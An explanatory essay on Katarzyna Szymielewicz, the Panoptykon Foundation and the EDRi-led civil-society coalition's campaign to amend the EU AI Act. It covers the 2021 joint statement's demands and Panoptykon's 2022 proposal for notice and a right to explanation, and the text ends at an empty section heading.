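# Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Panoptykon and the European Digital Rights coalition on the EU AI Act

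## Szymielewicz, Panoptykon and European Digital Rights before the AI Act, 2009 to early 2021

Katarzyna Szymielewicz is a Polish lawyer and activist. In 2009 she co-founded the Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw organisation that works on surveillance and human rights, and she is its president. From 2012 to 2020 she was vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital-rights organisations that includes Panoptykon. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. EDRi then coordinated a coalition of civil-society organisations that tried to change the text, and Panoptykon helped to draft the coalition's joint statement of November 2021, according to Statewatch's *Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first*. Szymielewicz's term at EDRi had ended by then, so any part she had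 in the campaign was through Panoptykon.

### Panoptykon's beginnings and methods

Szymielewicz practised commercial law before she worked on surveillance. She studied law at the University of Warsaw and development studies at the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. From 2005 to 2009 she was an associate at the international law firm Clifford Chance, where she specialised in data protection and other regulatory matters, according to *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, her speaker biography for Privacy Conference 2018.

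A group of lawyers founded Panoptykon in April 2009. For the first year it had no grants, and two of the founders, Szymielewicz and Małgorzata Szumańska, ran it as volunteers after working hours. This is Panoptykon's own account, given in EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* series (2017). The founders objected to the habit of treating new technology as a cure-all. Their first case concerned the data that Warsaw's public transport system collected about its passengers, according to Panoptykon Foundation's *What is Panoptykon*. The name comes from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching and so behave as if he always is.

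Szymielewicz's circle understood surveillance broadly, which links Panoptykon's early work on travel cards and cameras to its later part in the debate about AI. Ashoka's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* (2015), the profile that accompanied her election to a fellowship for social entrepreneurs, defines surveillance as any collection and processing of personal data to influence or manage the people concerned. That definition covers a bank's credit score as well as a camera in a school corridor.

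The European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon* lists four main ways the foundation works. It monitors law-making in Poland and the EU, intervenes legally, works with journalists, and teaches. Its legal work includes strategic litigation, meaning court cases that aim to settle a point of law for many more people than the claimant. Ashoka's profile of Szymielewicz gives figures for some of this work up to 2015: 520 requests for public information, 160 proposed amendments to laws in three years, more than 1,000 media appearances, and a pilot course that trained 80 teachers. These figures measure effort and give little indication of which amendments passed. The profile was also written to honour Szymielewicz, and it doesn't clearly separate her work from the foundation's. It is careless with dates too, saying that she joined EDRi in 2000, two years before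 the network began.

Szymielewicz also worked within government, sitting on the civic advisory board of Poland's minister for digital affairs from 2011 to 2016. In 2020, when the Polish government was building apps to enforce quarantine and trace contacts, Panoptykon published a manifesto, supported by more than 200 experts, on the technological response to the pandemic. The government then created a consultation body for the contact-tracing app and gave Panoptykon a seat. EDRi's *Annual Report* (2021) calls the resulting app acceptable on privacy, though it does so on a page of members' successes.

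### EDRi and the office of vice-president

EDRi was founded in June 2002. It had 32 member organisations in 20 European countries in 2012 and 44 members by 2020. Its Brussels office follows EU legislation full time, which few national organisations can afford to do, and its members contribute knowledge of their own countries.

EDRi's members govern the network. Under its *Acte constitutif* (2014), the statutes in force for much of Szymielewicz's term, each member organisation sends one delegate with one vote to a General Assembly, which decides the network's principles and policy objectives and elects its board. Between assemblies, a member such as Panoptykon takes part mostly by commenting on draft positions and supporting campaigns. In *Our Network*, which sets out the current rules, EDRi promises every member an equal voice in the network's political positions and asks members to inform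 the Brussels office when they lobby EU institutions themselves. Members therefore also lobby on their own, and a position that Panoptykon takes is not automatically EDRi's, or the other way round.

The vice-presidency is a governance role and does not involve drafting policy papers. The board approves the annual strategy, budget and work programme, and recommends policy objectives to the assembly, while executive directors run the organisation from day to day. The board picks the vice-president from among its members. The vice-president chairs board and assembly meetings when the president is away. Any act that binds the association needs the signatures of two board members, one of whom must be the president or the vice-president. Board members sit as individuals and do not represent their employers, as EDRi's *Board* stated in August 2021. Szymielewicz's seat therefore gave her a say over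 EDRi's direction and priorities, but it did not make Panoptykon a senior member.

EDRi's own records confirm when she started. EDRi's *board* (2012), a page from May of that year, lists Szymielewicz with Andreas Krisch of the Austrian group VIBE!AT and Ot van Daalen of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. EDRi's *Annual Report 2012* (2014) lists her as vice-president. The end date comes from biographies. *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, on the site of the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), gives 2012 to 2020, as does the Polish data-protection authority, UODO. Such biographies are usually based on text the subject supplies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. However, EDRi's board page of August 2021 is consistent with them. It lists Thomas Lohninger of the Austrian organisation epicenter.works as vice-president and no longer lists Szymielewicz. On these dates, her term ended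 before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and she held no office at EDRi at any stage of the law's passage.

### From data protection to automated decisions

The largest EU law of Szymielewicz's years on the board was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Commission proposed in January 2012, just as she was starting. EDRi analysed the proposal, published amendments to it and built a website where anyone could browse the text and follow the parliamentary committees' timetable. It also took two delegations of member organisations to the European Parliament. A decade later, the coalition on the AI Act similarly responded to a proposal with replacement wording.

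It is hard to say how much of this was Szymielewicz's doing. EDRi reported the work as the network's and credited no individual. Ashoka credits her with getting recommendations on privacy into statements of the European Parliament, but doesn't explain how. Her four years of data-protection work at Clifford Chance, which ended in 2009, would presumably have made her an obvious person to ask.

Of the issues from those years, profiling connects most directly to the AI Act. Profiling means using data about people to sort them into categories or predict what they will do. The usual objection is that this invades privacy. The 2015 profile of Szymielewicz also treats it as a matter of equal treatment, because people can lose access to things that others get if a prediction puts them in the wrong group. In 2017 Panoptykon listed profiling in public services among the subjects it had brought into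 the Polish media. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), where Szymielewicz is a senior adviser, describes her focus as algorithmic accountability and the explainability of AI-supported decisions.

The GDPR dealt with part of this by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It also entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The word "solely" weakens the restriction, because if a clerk signs off on the computer's score, the bank or welfare office can argue that a human made the decision and that the restriction does not apply.

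Panoptykon sought a stronger rule in Poland. In June 2019 the foundation announced that bank customers there would have a right to an explanation of how a bank had assessed their creditworthiness. In Panoptykon Foundation's *personal data*, a page of news items, it attributed the change to its own initiative and called the right the first of its kind in Europe and a higher standard than the GDPR's. Panoptykon had an interest in making these claims, but the case is still the clearest forerunner of what it later wanted from the AI Act. The case was also more useful than an abstract demand because a member state had already written such a right into law for a whole industry. The announcement does not mention Szymielewicz.

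AI was only one of Szymielewicz's subjects at the time. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists an essay on large online platforms as her featured work. In it, she asks whether the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2020, could reset the rules for big technology companies without forcing them to make their services work with competitors' services.

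The EDRi network, meanwhile, counted AI and biometrics among its policy topics in 2019 and held a workshop for members on AI strategy in 2020. In November 2020 it launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign in five countries for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, meaning the use of faces and other bodily features to identify or track people in public at scale. Panoptykon had taken a different approach in its bank rule and its work on the contact-tracing app, accepting that a system would exist and setting conditions on it. The coalition's later texts on the AI Act contained demands for both bans and conditions.

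### The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021

The Commission had set out its first ideas in a White Paper in February 2020 and published the proposed law fourteen months later. The proposal sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and attaches heavier rules to higher risk:

- It bans a handful of practices outright. These are certain kinds of harmful manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, and police use of live remote biometric identification in public places, for which it allows several exceptions.
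- It permits high-risk systems on conditions. The category covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in fields that include education, recruitment, credit, welfare, policing, migration and the courts.
- It requires disclosure for some other uses, so that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- It leaves all remaining systems free of new duties.

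Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and, in most cases, certify for itself that the system complies. It then enters the system in a public EU database. The company or authority that uses the system on people has far fewer duties. This "user", called the deployer in the final law, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs.

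This is the logic of product safety. It works well enough for lifts and toys, but it gives almost no role to affected people, those whom the system helps to make decisions about. The proposal gave them no right to an explanation and no way to complain to an authority under the Act. It also did not require a welfare office to assess how a system might affect people's rights before using it.

A Commission proposal is a first draft. In the European Parliament, committees consider it, members propose amendments, and the full house votes on a position. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agrees on its own version. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council must each approve. Organisations without a vote have their best chance to influence the text early, while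 members of Parliament are looking for amendments to propose.

### The open letter of 20 April 2021

The day before the proposal came out, EDRi published an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. It was the latest of several appeals. A civil-society letter of 12 January had asked for "red lines" against uses of AI that violate fundamental rights. eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire* reports that 116 members of the European Parliament backed that call on 8 March. On 1 April, a group of 51 organisations asked for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance.

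The Panoptykon Foundation was one of fourteen members that signed the April letter with EDRi. The signatories were organisations, so the letter is evidence of Panoptykon's position but does not show who at the foundation worked on it, or whether anyone did more than agree to sign.

The signatories were responding to a leaked draft from January 2021. In the letter, EDRi (2021) welcomed the idea of a list of prohibited practices but said the list omitted predictive policing and risk assessment in criminal justice, biometric mass surveillance, AI at borders and in migration control, and systems that claim to recognise sensitive characteristics. The signatories most sharply criticised a clause that let public authorities continue "prohibited" practices to safeguard public security. They also asked the Commission to leave enforcement to the existing data-protection authorities, with more money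 and expertise, and to drop its plan for a new European AI board. They wanted consumer and rights groups to be able to seek collective redress, as they can under the GDPR.

The letter of 20 April appeared a day before the proposal and can hardly have altered it, though the earlier appeals may have. The published text no longer contained the general exception for public security. Most of the other requests were not met. The new board stayed, collective redress was absent, and predictive policing and migration control were listed as high-risk rather than banned. Sarah Chander, EDRi's senior policy adviser, wrote in a Euronews opinion piece that the exceptions to "the already narrow prohibition" still left ample room for biometric monitoring (Chander, 2021). On 10 May von der Leyen (2021) told members of Parliament that the leaked draft had not reflected the Commission's final position, and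 that the "unconditional" use of remote biometric identification in public was particularly intrusive. Her wording left open conditional use, which was what EDRi was objecting to.

The letter's last demand, the closest to Panoptykon's own work, was that the EU database cover every high-risk system in the private sector and every AI system in the public sector, whatever its risk level, and that affected people and civil society be able to request detailed information about those systems. People could then have learned how a system works in general, but not why it had counted against them, which Panoptykon's rule for Polish bank customers addressed.

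## The joint statement of November 2021

On 3 August 2021, EDRi responded to the Commission's call for comments on its proposal. In *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), EDRi objected mainly that the proposal left most AI systems unregulated, placed too few duties on deployers, and gave affected people no way to seek redress, individually or collectively. EDRi blamed the product-safety model, because the harm an AI system does depends heavily on who uses it and on whom, and companies often sell AI as a service that keeps changing after the sale.

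EDRi also relied on a legal argument that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had made the month before in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Because the Commission wanted one set of rules for the whole single market, member states would have to stop applying conflicting national rules, even ones that protected people better. On that reading, the Act could have threatened rules like the Polish bank customers' right to an explanation.

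Panoptykon was one of thirteen organisations that EDRi thanked for contributing. The Commission wanted a court or other authority to approve police use of live facial recognition in advance. EDRi doubted that this would restrain a determined government, and cited Panoptykon's pending complaint at the European Court of Human Rights about the lack of effective supervision of state surveillance in Poland.

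Several of EDRi's later co-drafters also answered the consultation separately. Their papers include Access Now's *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Fair Trials' *EU Commission ‘AI Act’ Consultation* (2021), Bits of Freedom's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) and AlgorithmWatch's *Draft AI Act*. No submission by Panoptykon alone is known, though one may exist. The foundation did respond to a consultation by the Council of Europe, which is not part of the EU.

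### The ten drafters

On 30 November 2021 the coalition published the joint statement *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), addressed to the Parliament, the Council and the governments of the member states. Ten organisations drafted it. Six work on digital rights: EDRi, Access Now, Panoptykon, the Austrian group epicenter.works, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, and AlgorithmWatch, which specialises in automated decisions. The European Disability Forum spoke for disabled people, Fair Trials for people facing criminal charges, and PICUM for undocumented migrants. ANEC represents consumers in the bodies that write technical standards.

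The drafters did not say who wrote which part. Some demands are easy to attribute by guessing from the drafters' fields, such as accessibility to the European Disability Forum. Guessing would be unreliable for most of the others, because the drafters had been making similar points for months. For example, the headings of Access Now's August submission already include criteria for prohibited practices, the lack of duties on deployers, and a wider EU database.

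Even less is recorded about Szymielewicz's personal part. The statement lists Panoptykon as a drafter and signatory but names no individuals. Computer Weekly's *Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act* quoted Sarah Chander of EDRi. EDRi's August submission thanks sixteen people by name, and Szymielewicz is not one of them, but it thanks EDRi's members only as organisations. As Panoptykon's president, she presumably approved the joint statement, but nothing shows that she wrote any of it.

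### Risk categories and prohibitions

The first of the nine demands concerned how the law could change over time. The proposal would let the Commission add systems to the high-risk list, but only within eight fixed areas, and would give it no procedure for adding to the list of bans or the list of systems that need only disclosure. The joint statement called the risk-based approach "dysfunctional" because risk depends on where and how someone uses a system, which nobody can fully determine in advance.

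The signatories still worked within the risk-based approach. They asked for criteria and an updating procedure for both closed lists, a power to create new high-risk areas, and the immediate addition of healthcare and insurance as high-risk areas. AlgorithmWatch, which co-drafted the statement, was openly reluctant. Its *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* prefaces the demand with "If this risk-based approach will be adopted".

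The second demand was for stronger prohibitions, and the drafters wanted to widen all four that the Commission had proposed. Two covered AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits their vulnerabilities, but only if it causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The drafters wanted to delete that condition, arguing that such systems undermine people's autonomy, which is harm enough. Bits of Freedom had made a more practical argument in August, that individuals would have to prove the harm and can rarely get the evidence. The drafters also wanted the ban on exploitation, which the Commission had limited to age and disability, to cover any sensitive or protected characteristic, including economic and migration status. Without the harm condition, though, the two bans would depend largely on whether a system "materially distorts" behaviour, and the drafters offered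 no test for telling distortion from ordinary persuasion.

The third ban was on social scoring by public authorities. The joint statement called for extending it to companies and removing the references to "trustworthiness", to a single score and to scoring over a period of time. EDRi had explained in August why such wording mattered, using the example of SyRI, a system the Dutch government had used to score people's risk of welfare fraud. A tool like that would probably have escaped the ban because it serves one specific purpose and doesn't produce a general verdict on a citizen.

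The joint statement would remove the exceptions from the fourth ban, on live remote biometric identification by the police, and extend it to all other users and to searches of recorded footage. In EDRi's view, the delay between recording and searching makes no difference to people's rights, and searching recordings can be more invasive because the police can combine footage from many places and dates. EDRi also objected that the Commission would ban only the use of live systems. An authority could still buy and install the cameras and software, and would then need only an authorisation to switch them on. The joint statement would therefore also ban selling systems if their prohibited use is reasonably foreseeable.

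The drafters also proposed five new bans:

- emotion recognition, meaning systems that claim to infer feelings or mental states from people's bodies or behaviour;
- biometric categorisation that tracks or judges people in public places, or sorts them by protected characteristics or gender identity;
- "AI physiognomy", which uses data about the body to guess at character or at political and religious beliefs;
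- predictions, profiles and risk assessments that police and criminal-justice authorities use to predict crime;
- profiling and risk assessment in immigration enforcement, where this restricts the right to seek asylum or makes procedures less fair.

The Commission had required only disclosure for most emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. EDRi answered that disclosure doesn't remove the harm, since an employee whose boss disciplines them for showing the wrong emotions is hardly better off for knowing that a computer was monitoring them. EDRi argued separately that emotion recognition has no scientific basis and that it violates human dignity. Better evidence could in principle refute only the first argument, and EDRi maintained that no gain in accuracy would make the practice acceptable.

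The proposed ban on migration profiling was narrower than the one on predictive policing because it applied only where profiling affected asylum or fairness. The summary in EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) omits this condition and describes a full ban on profiling and risk assessment in migration.

### Duties on deployers and public information

The third demand was for more duties on deployers, since the Commission had given them few. The drafters argued that a provider who checks a system before selling it cannot foresee every use. For example, a company that sells the same scoring tool to several welfare offices will not know which claimants each office plans to score or what the staff will do with the scores.

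They therefore wanted every deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. The deployer would identify the groups the system was likely to affect, and assess its impact on their rights, its accessibility to disabled people, and its effects on the environment and the public interest. It would have to repeat this for each new deployment, check that the system complied with the Act, and publish the results in the EU database. The drafters did not say what should happen if the assessment was unfavourable, which the coalition addressed in its 2022 amendments. They also left out a duty to consult the affected groups, which EDRi had requested in August.

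The fourth demand, on transparency, followed from the third. The proposed EU database would have shown that a high-risk product existed, but not which authority or company was using it, or for what. The drafters wanted deployers to register each use, with its purpose and the results of the impact assessment, and providers to publish the general logic and main design choices of their systems. The drafters asked more of deployers than the signatories of the April letter had, but did not repeat that letter's request to include lower-risk systems in the public sector.

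The joint statement also identified an inconsistency in the rules on telling people about AI. The Commission's proposal would have required notice to someone talking to a chatbot, but not to someone whose job application a high-risk system was helping to assess. The statement called for notice in both cases, including the operator's identity, the system's purpose, information on the right to request an explanation and, for high-risk systems, a link to the database entry. It also called for an end to the exemption from notice for systems that the law authorises for detecting and prosecuting crime.

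### Rights and redress

The fifth demand would have added two individual rights to a proposal that had none. One was a right not to be subject to a system that is prohibited or does not comply with the Act. The other was a right to a clear and intelligible explanation of any decision taken "with the assistance of" a system within the Act's scope.

The phrase "with the assistance of" avoids the loophole that the word "solely" leaves in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The drafters also did not limit the right to high-risk systems. But they did not specify what an explanation had to contain, so a welfare office could give a clear and intelligible explanation that was of no use to anyone wanting to challenge the decision.

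This demand was the closest to Panoptykon's earlier work on bank credit. It may also have been new to the network's position on the Act, because the recommendations listed at the front of EDRi's August submission include ways to contest AI systems and seek redress, but no right to an explanation. The evidence is consistent with Panoptykon having brought the idea to the joint statement, but this is conjecture, since there were ten drafters and there is no record of who wrote what.

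To make the rights enforceable, the statement called for an effective remedy for individuals and groups. The Commission had given civil-society groups no role in investigations, and the statement called for public-interest organisations to be able to complain to a national authority, which would then have to investigate. Such complaints matter most when the people affected don't know that an AI system was involved, or have each lost too little to make a case worthwhile.

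### Accessibility, the environment, standards and exemptions

The sixth and seventh demands would have turned voluntary commitments into duties for AI systems at every level of risk. For systems outside the high-risk category, the Commission had left accessibility for disabled people to voluntary codes of conduct. The drafters wanted binding requirements in line with existing EU accessibility law. The Commission had also treated environmental sustainability as voluntary, and the drafters wanted public figures on AI systems' resource use and greenhouse gas emissions, including those from data centres and hardware.

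The eighth demand concerned technical standards. Under the proposal, a provider could show that it complied with the Act by following standards written by European standardisation organisations, which the statement called "opaque private bodies" that industry largely dominates. The statement asked that these standards be confined to technical matters, and treated how to reduce bias in a system, for example, as a political question for legislators. It also called for civil society to have a real part in standard-setting, and for harmonisation to leave national laws on transparency and non-discrimination intact. This last change would have addressed the worry about stronger national rules.

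In the ninth demand, the drafters wanted to remove the Commission's exemption for AI in the EU's existing large-scale databases, such as those that hold data on asylum seekers and visa applicants. They also wanted the Act to bind EU companies whose systems affect people outside the EU, and asked for better protection of the data of people under guardianship. They thought the Commission's staffing estimate for national supervisors, between 1 and 25 full-time posts per country, was clearly too low.

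### The signatories

Sources disagree about how many organisations signed, most likely because some signed late. The statement's opening paragraph gives 114, as do Computer Weekly and JURIST's *Civil groups urge EU to amend AI law for fundamental rights protection* (2021). Statewatch, European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021) and Pingen's *Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA* (2022) give 115, and AlgorithmWatch published a numbered list of 115. But the list at the end of the statement has 120 names, including Human Rights Watch and four others missing from AlgorithmWatch's list. EDRi's launch page also gives a total of 120 (EDRi and 119 others), though the list on that page later grew to 124. Its last entry, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, is out of alphabetical order and appears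 to have been added late. Without it the total is 123, the number in EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a later paper by the coalition.

The signatories ranged well beyond digital rights groups. They included Amnesty International, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, the European Network Against Racism, the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The Polish signatories were Panoptykon, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights and the Moje Państwo Foundation. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about extreme risks from advanced AI, also signed, although none of the nine demands deals with such risks.

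A footnote calls the text a "baseline agreement" and adds that some signatories have more specific and extensive positions, which the statement does not limit. EDRi, for example, had asked in August for a ban on invasive monitoring and algorithmic management at work and in education, but the joint statement contains no such ban. The statement therefore shows what Panoptykon was willing to support in November 2021, but not everything the foundation wanted.

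### The industry associations

National associations of AI companies had answered the same consultation with different priorities. The European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), dated 6 August, is a joint paper by seven of them, including Fundacja Digital Poland. They thought the proposal's definition of AI was so broad that it could cover almost any software. They also called the training data requirements unrealistic, asked for guidelines for each industry, and wanted start-ups to be able to test products without a regulator's involvement. DOT Europe (2021), a trade association for internet companies, also wanted more focused definitions and objected to "impractical" rules on training data.

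EDRi, by contrast, had welcomed the broad definition. Under the Commission's proposal, that definition would usually have required little of a company with ordinary software. The companies' complaint had more force against the joint statement, which called for accessibility and environmental duties for all AI systems and a right to an explanation for any system within the Act's scope. With those additions, a broad definition would have placed real obligations on far more companies.

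The two sides were closer on biometric surveillance. The European AI Forum called the Commission's exceptions "worrisome" and wanted the ban to cover searches of recorded footage, with no exemptions for particular crimes. Its members wanted the ban to apply to public authorities and private companies acting for them, whereas the coalition also wanted to stop shops and stadiums from identifying people for their own purposes.

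## How the coalition divided the drafting in 2022, and Panoptykon's paper on transparency

In May 2022 the coalition published its issue papers, which turned the nine demands of the joint statement into proposed amendments. EDRi's *The EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* lists fifteen papers and names a lead drafter for most of them. Access Now lists fourteen, without the one on technical standards, but names several leads that are missing from EDRi's list. Together the two lists give this division of work:

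| Subject of the paper | Lead |
|---|---|
| Updating the risk categories | Access Now |
| Ban on remote biometric identification in public places | EDRi and Access Now |
| Ban on predictive policing | Fair Trials and EDRi |
| Migration and borders | No single lead: Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, Statewatch and Petra Molnar |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Access Now, EDRi and European Disability Forum |
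| Ban on biometric categorisation | Access Now and EDRi |
| Safeguards for permitted biometric systems | EDRi and Access Now |
| Deployers' duties and impact assessments | EDRi |
| Public transparency and the EU database | AlgorithmWatch |
| Transparency for affected people | Panoptykon |
| Rights and redress | EDRi |
| Accessibility | European Disability Forum |
| Environmental sustainability | AlgorithmWatch |
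| Military and national security uses | European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) |
| Technical standards | None named |

EDRi names nine organisations as drafters. ECNL is new, while ANEC and epicenter.works, which had helped draft the joint statement, are missing. ANEC was the specialist in technical standards, which may be why neither list names a lead on that subject. But EDRi's list of drafters is not exhaustive, so ANEC may still have contributed.

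EDRi and Access Now led or co-led most of the papers. Panoptykon led the one on transparency, a subject close to its earlier work on bank credit. This paper is the first text of the campaign that can fairly be considered mainly Panoptykon's, though the other organisations also signed it.

EDRi's own paper on deployers' duties, *Introduce obligations on users of high-risk AI systems*, settled two points that the joint statement had left open. A deployer that could not find adequate ways to reduce the risks it had identified would not be allowed to use the system. Deployers would also have to invite comments on their impact assessments from bodies such as equality and data-protection authorities, and give them six weeks to reply. If a system put a particular group at risk, the deployer would have to notify that group's representatives. The paper argued that relying on providers to fix every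 problem would let large technology firms set the terms of public services. It also cited the Netherlands, where the interior ministry already had a human rights assessment for algorithms.

### The draft and its authors

The fullest text of Panoptykon's paper is in EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, an undated working draft that combines four of the papers. Many of its amendments are numbered 5, and the same placeholder text appears under several headings. The draft probably predates the published papers, because EDRi's published paper on deployers' duties quotes a speech the Dutch digitalisation minister gave on 30 March 2022, and the nearly identical passage in the draft lacks the quotation.

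EDRi's *European Parliament* (2023), a later appeal to the Parliament's members, links to a version of the paper on Panoptykon's website. That version's file name ends in "without_amendment_text", and the published papers on deployers' duties and on redress also only summarise their amendments. The legal wording discussed below therefore comes from the draft, and Panoptykon may have changed it before publication.

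The draft names organisations but no individual authors. Two people who later worked on the AI Act for coalition members are possible authors, though no evidence ties either to the paper. Filip Konopczyński was in charge of AI regulation at Panoptykon by 2023, according to Lambda Days' *Filip Konopczyński*, a conference biography, but his English articles in Panoptykon Foundation's *Publications* begin only in February 2023. Karolina Iwańska was at ECNL by April 2024, when Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024) criticised the adopted law in *Packed with Loopholes*.

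Szymielewicz's name is not on the draft either, but in September 2021 she had explained a related subject, digital profiling, in a video for Mozilla. Panoptykon's introduction to the video mentioned algorithms that help people decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or insurance. Panoptykon's 2022 paper is about decisions of this kind, which people make with advice from software.

### The gap in the law

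Article 52 of the Commission's proposal was the only provision that required anyone to tell people about AI. It covered chatbots and other systems that interact with people, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes. The drafters argued that all of these carry a risk of manipulation or deception. They thought notice mattered even more where a system could change someone's life, legal situation or social status. The joint statement had already objected that job applicants would get no notice, and the drafters now raised the same objection for people claiming benefits. Where Article 52 did apply, people would learn that an AI system was in use, but not its purpose or who was operating it.

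The drafters then gave three reasons why the GDPR didn't fill the gap. First, the GDPR applies only to personal data, while an AI system may also rely on other information, such as statistics about a neighbourhood. Second, its duty to explain a system's logic applies only to the decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing. Third, even for those decisions, a right to an explanation is uncertain. The drafters cited Sandra Wachter and colleagues, legal scholars who had argued that Article 22 gives people other remedies, such as human intervention, but not a right to an explanation.

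The drafters also pointed out that EU law already obliges public authorities to give reasons for their decisions, and they wanted the AI Act to adapt that duty to decisions made with AI. On this view, a welfare office that couldn't explain a refusal because software had contributed to it would be failing to meet an existing duty.

Other organisations also worked on the same problem. Computer Weekly reported that on 31 March 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed recognising "affected persons" as distinct actors in the Act. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the more sceptical view that a right to explanation adds little, partly because the proposal already required some algorithmic transparency. But providers mostly owed that transparency to deployers and supervisory authorities, not to the people affected.

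### Notice

Panoptykon's first remedy was to extend the duty of notice to two more groups of systems. One was high-risk systems. The amendment's justification refers to all high-risk systems, but its text covers only those on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and welfare, not AI in products such as medical devices.

The other, much larger group covered any system intended to evaluate or profile people, predict their behaviour, recommend things to them based on their behaviour or traits, or influence their access to goods and services. The drafters' examples include personalised pricing, health and lifestyle monitoring, targeted advertising, content recommendation, and search engines that rely on an assessment of the user. Most of these were outside the high-risk category, but the drafters thought they carried risks of manipulation, discrimination and harm to consumers.

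The contents of the notice largely follow the joint statement, except that the amendment doesn't expressly require the deployer's identity, even though its drafters complained that the Commission's version did not require it. An applicant or claimant will usually know whom they applied to, though.

The draft is also inconsistent about the police. In the justification, the drafters accept that the authorities may withhold notice if strictly necessary to avoid obstructing proceedings. That was a concession, since the joint statement had called for ending the exemption for crime detection. But the new clause on high-risk systems has no exception, so read literally, it would have required the police to tell a suspect about any listed high-risk system they were using on him.

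Notice would not have satisfied everyone in the coalition. According to a footnote, the European Disability Forum wanted to ban systems that assess CVs and benefits claims, the same examples on which Panoptykon had based its case for notice.

### An explanation on request

The second remedy was a right to an explanation when a decision made "by or with the assistance of" one of these systems had legal effects on someone or otherwise affected them significantly. The drafters suggested interpreting "significantly" according to existing guidance on the GDPR, whose examples include decisions about a person's finances, education or employment and even some targeted advertising. A shop's ordinary product recommendations would therefore require notice but usually no explanation.

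The joint statement had asked for a "clear and intelligible" explanation without defining its content. The draft lists six things that the deployer would have to provide:

- (a) the reasoning behind the system's outcome in this particular case, in plain language;
- (b) the personal data or other information that had a significant impact on the outcome;
- (c) the category or group in which the system had placed the person;
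- (d) whether the system had produced the same outcome for people in similar circumstances or with similar input data, and if not, why it had treated this person differently;
- (e) whether a human had been meaningfully involved, and how far the system's outcome had influenced them;
- (f) the person's rights to a remedy, including the right to complain to the national authority.

A deployer could satisfy (a) with a polished but uninformative paragraph. Items (b) and (c) are harder to evade because they require facts that the person can check. Item (e) covers the human's part in the decision. Under the draft, that part would no longer determine whether the deployer owed an explanation.

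Item (f) would have meant little under the Commission's proposal, which gave affected people no remedies. *Ensure rights and redress for people impacted by AI systems*, the paper EDRi led, proposed some. A person could complain to a national authority, which would have to report the outcome within three months, or could take the deployer to court and claim compensation. Public-interest organisations could complain on someone's behalf or on their own initiative. The paper stressed how hard it is to prove a case without information about the system, and asked legislators to treat its redress amendments as a package. Panoptykon's paper similarly depended on the rest of the campaign, since an explanation is far less useful to someone who has nowhere to complain.

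### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a job along with 200 other people. Software ranks the CVs and puts hers 60th. A recruiter reads her CV with the ranking on the screen and rejects her.

Under the 2021 proposal, nobody would have had to tell the applicant that the software existed. The proposal classed recruitment software as high-risk, so she could have found the product in the EU database, but the entry wouldn't have shown that this employer had used it.

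Data-protection law would have given her somewhat more. She could have asked the employer for a copy of her personal data, which would probably include her ranking if the employer had kept it. To learn about the logic behind the ranking, she would have had to show that the decision was solely automated, and the employer would answer that a recruiter had read her CV. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, lists recruitment among the fields where software may replace or support a human decision. An applicant can't tell which has happened.

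The applicant's position has been stronger since December 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be a "decision" if a third party draws strongly on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* describes the ruling. The applicant could argue that the ranking was likewise the real decision. Her case would be less clear than the borrower's, because the credit score came from a separate company and the employer may have run the ranking software itself. She would also have to show that the recruiter relied heavily on the ranking, which is one of the things she would be trying to find out.

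Under Panoptykon's amendment, the employer would have had to tell the applicant about the software and her right to an explanation. Without an explanation, she would have had only a rejection letter and perhaps a number. If she asked for an explanation, she might learn that the software had marked her down for a two-year gap in employment and put her in a group labelled as likely to leave early, and that the recruiter had given the label some weight. If she had spent those two years on maternity leave, she would then have the beginnings of a discrimination claim.

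However, the draft sets no deadline for the employer's answer and doesn't specify whether notice must come before the system is used or may come afterwards. Applicants also have to ask for an explanation, whereas *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that deployers offer explanations without being asked.

### Costs and difficulties

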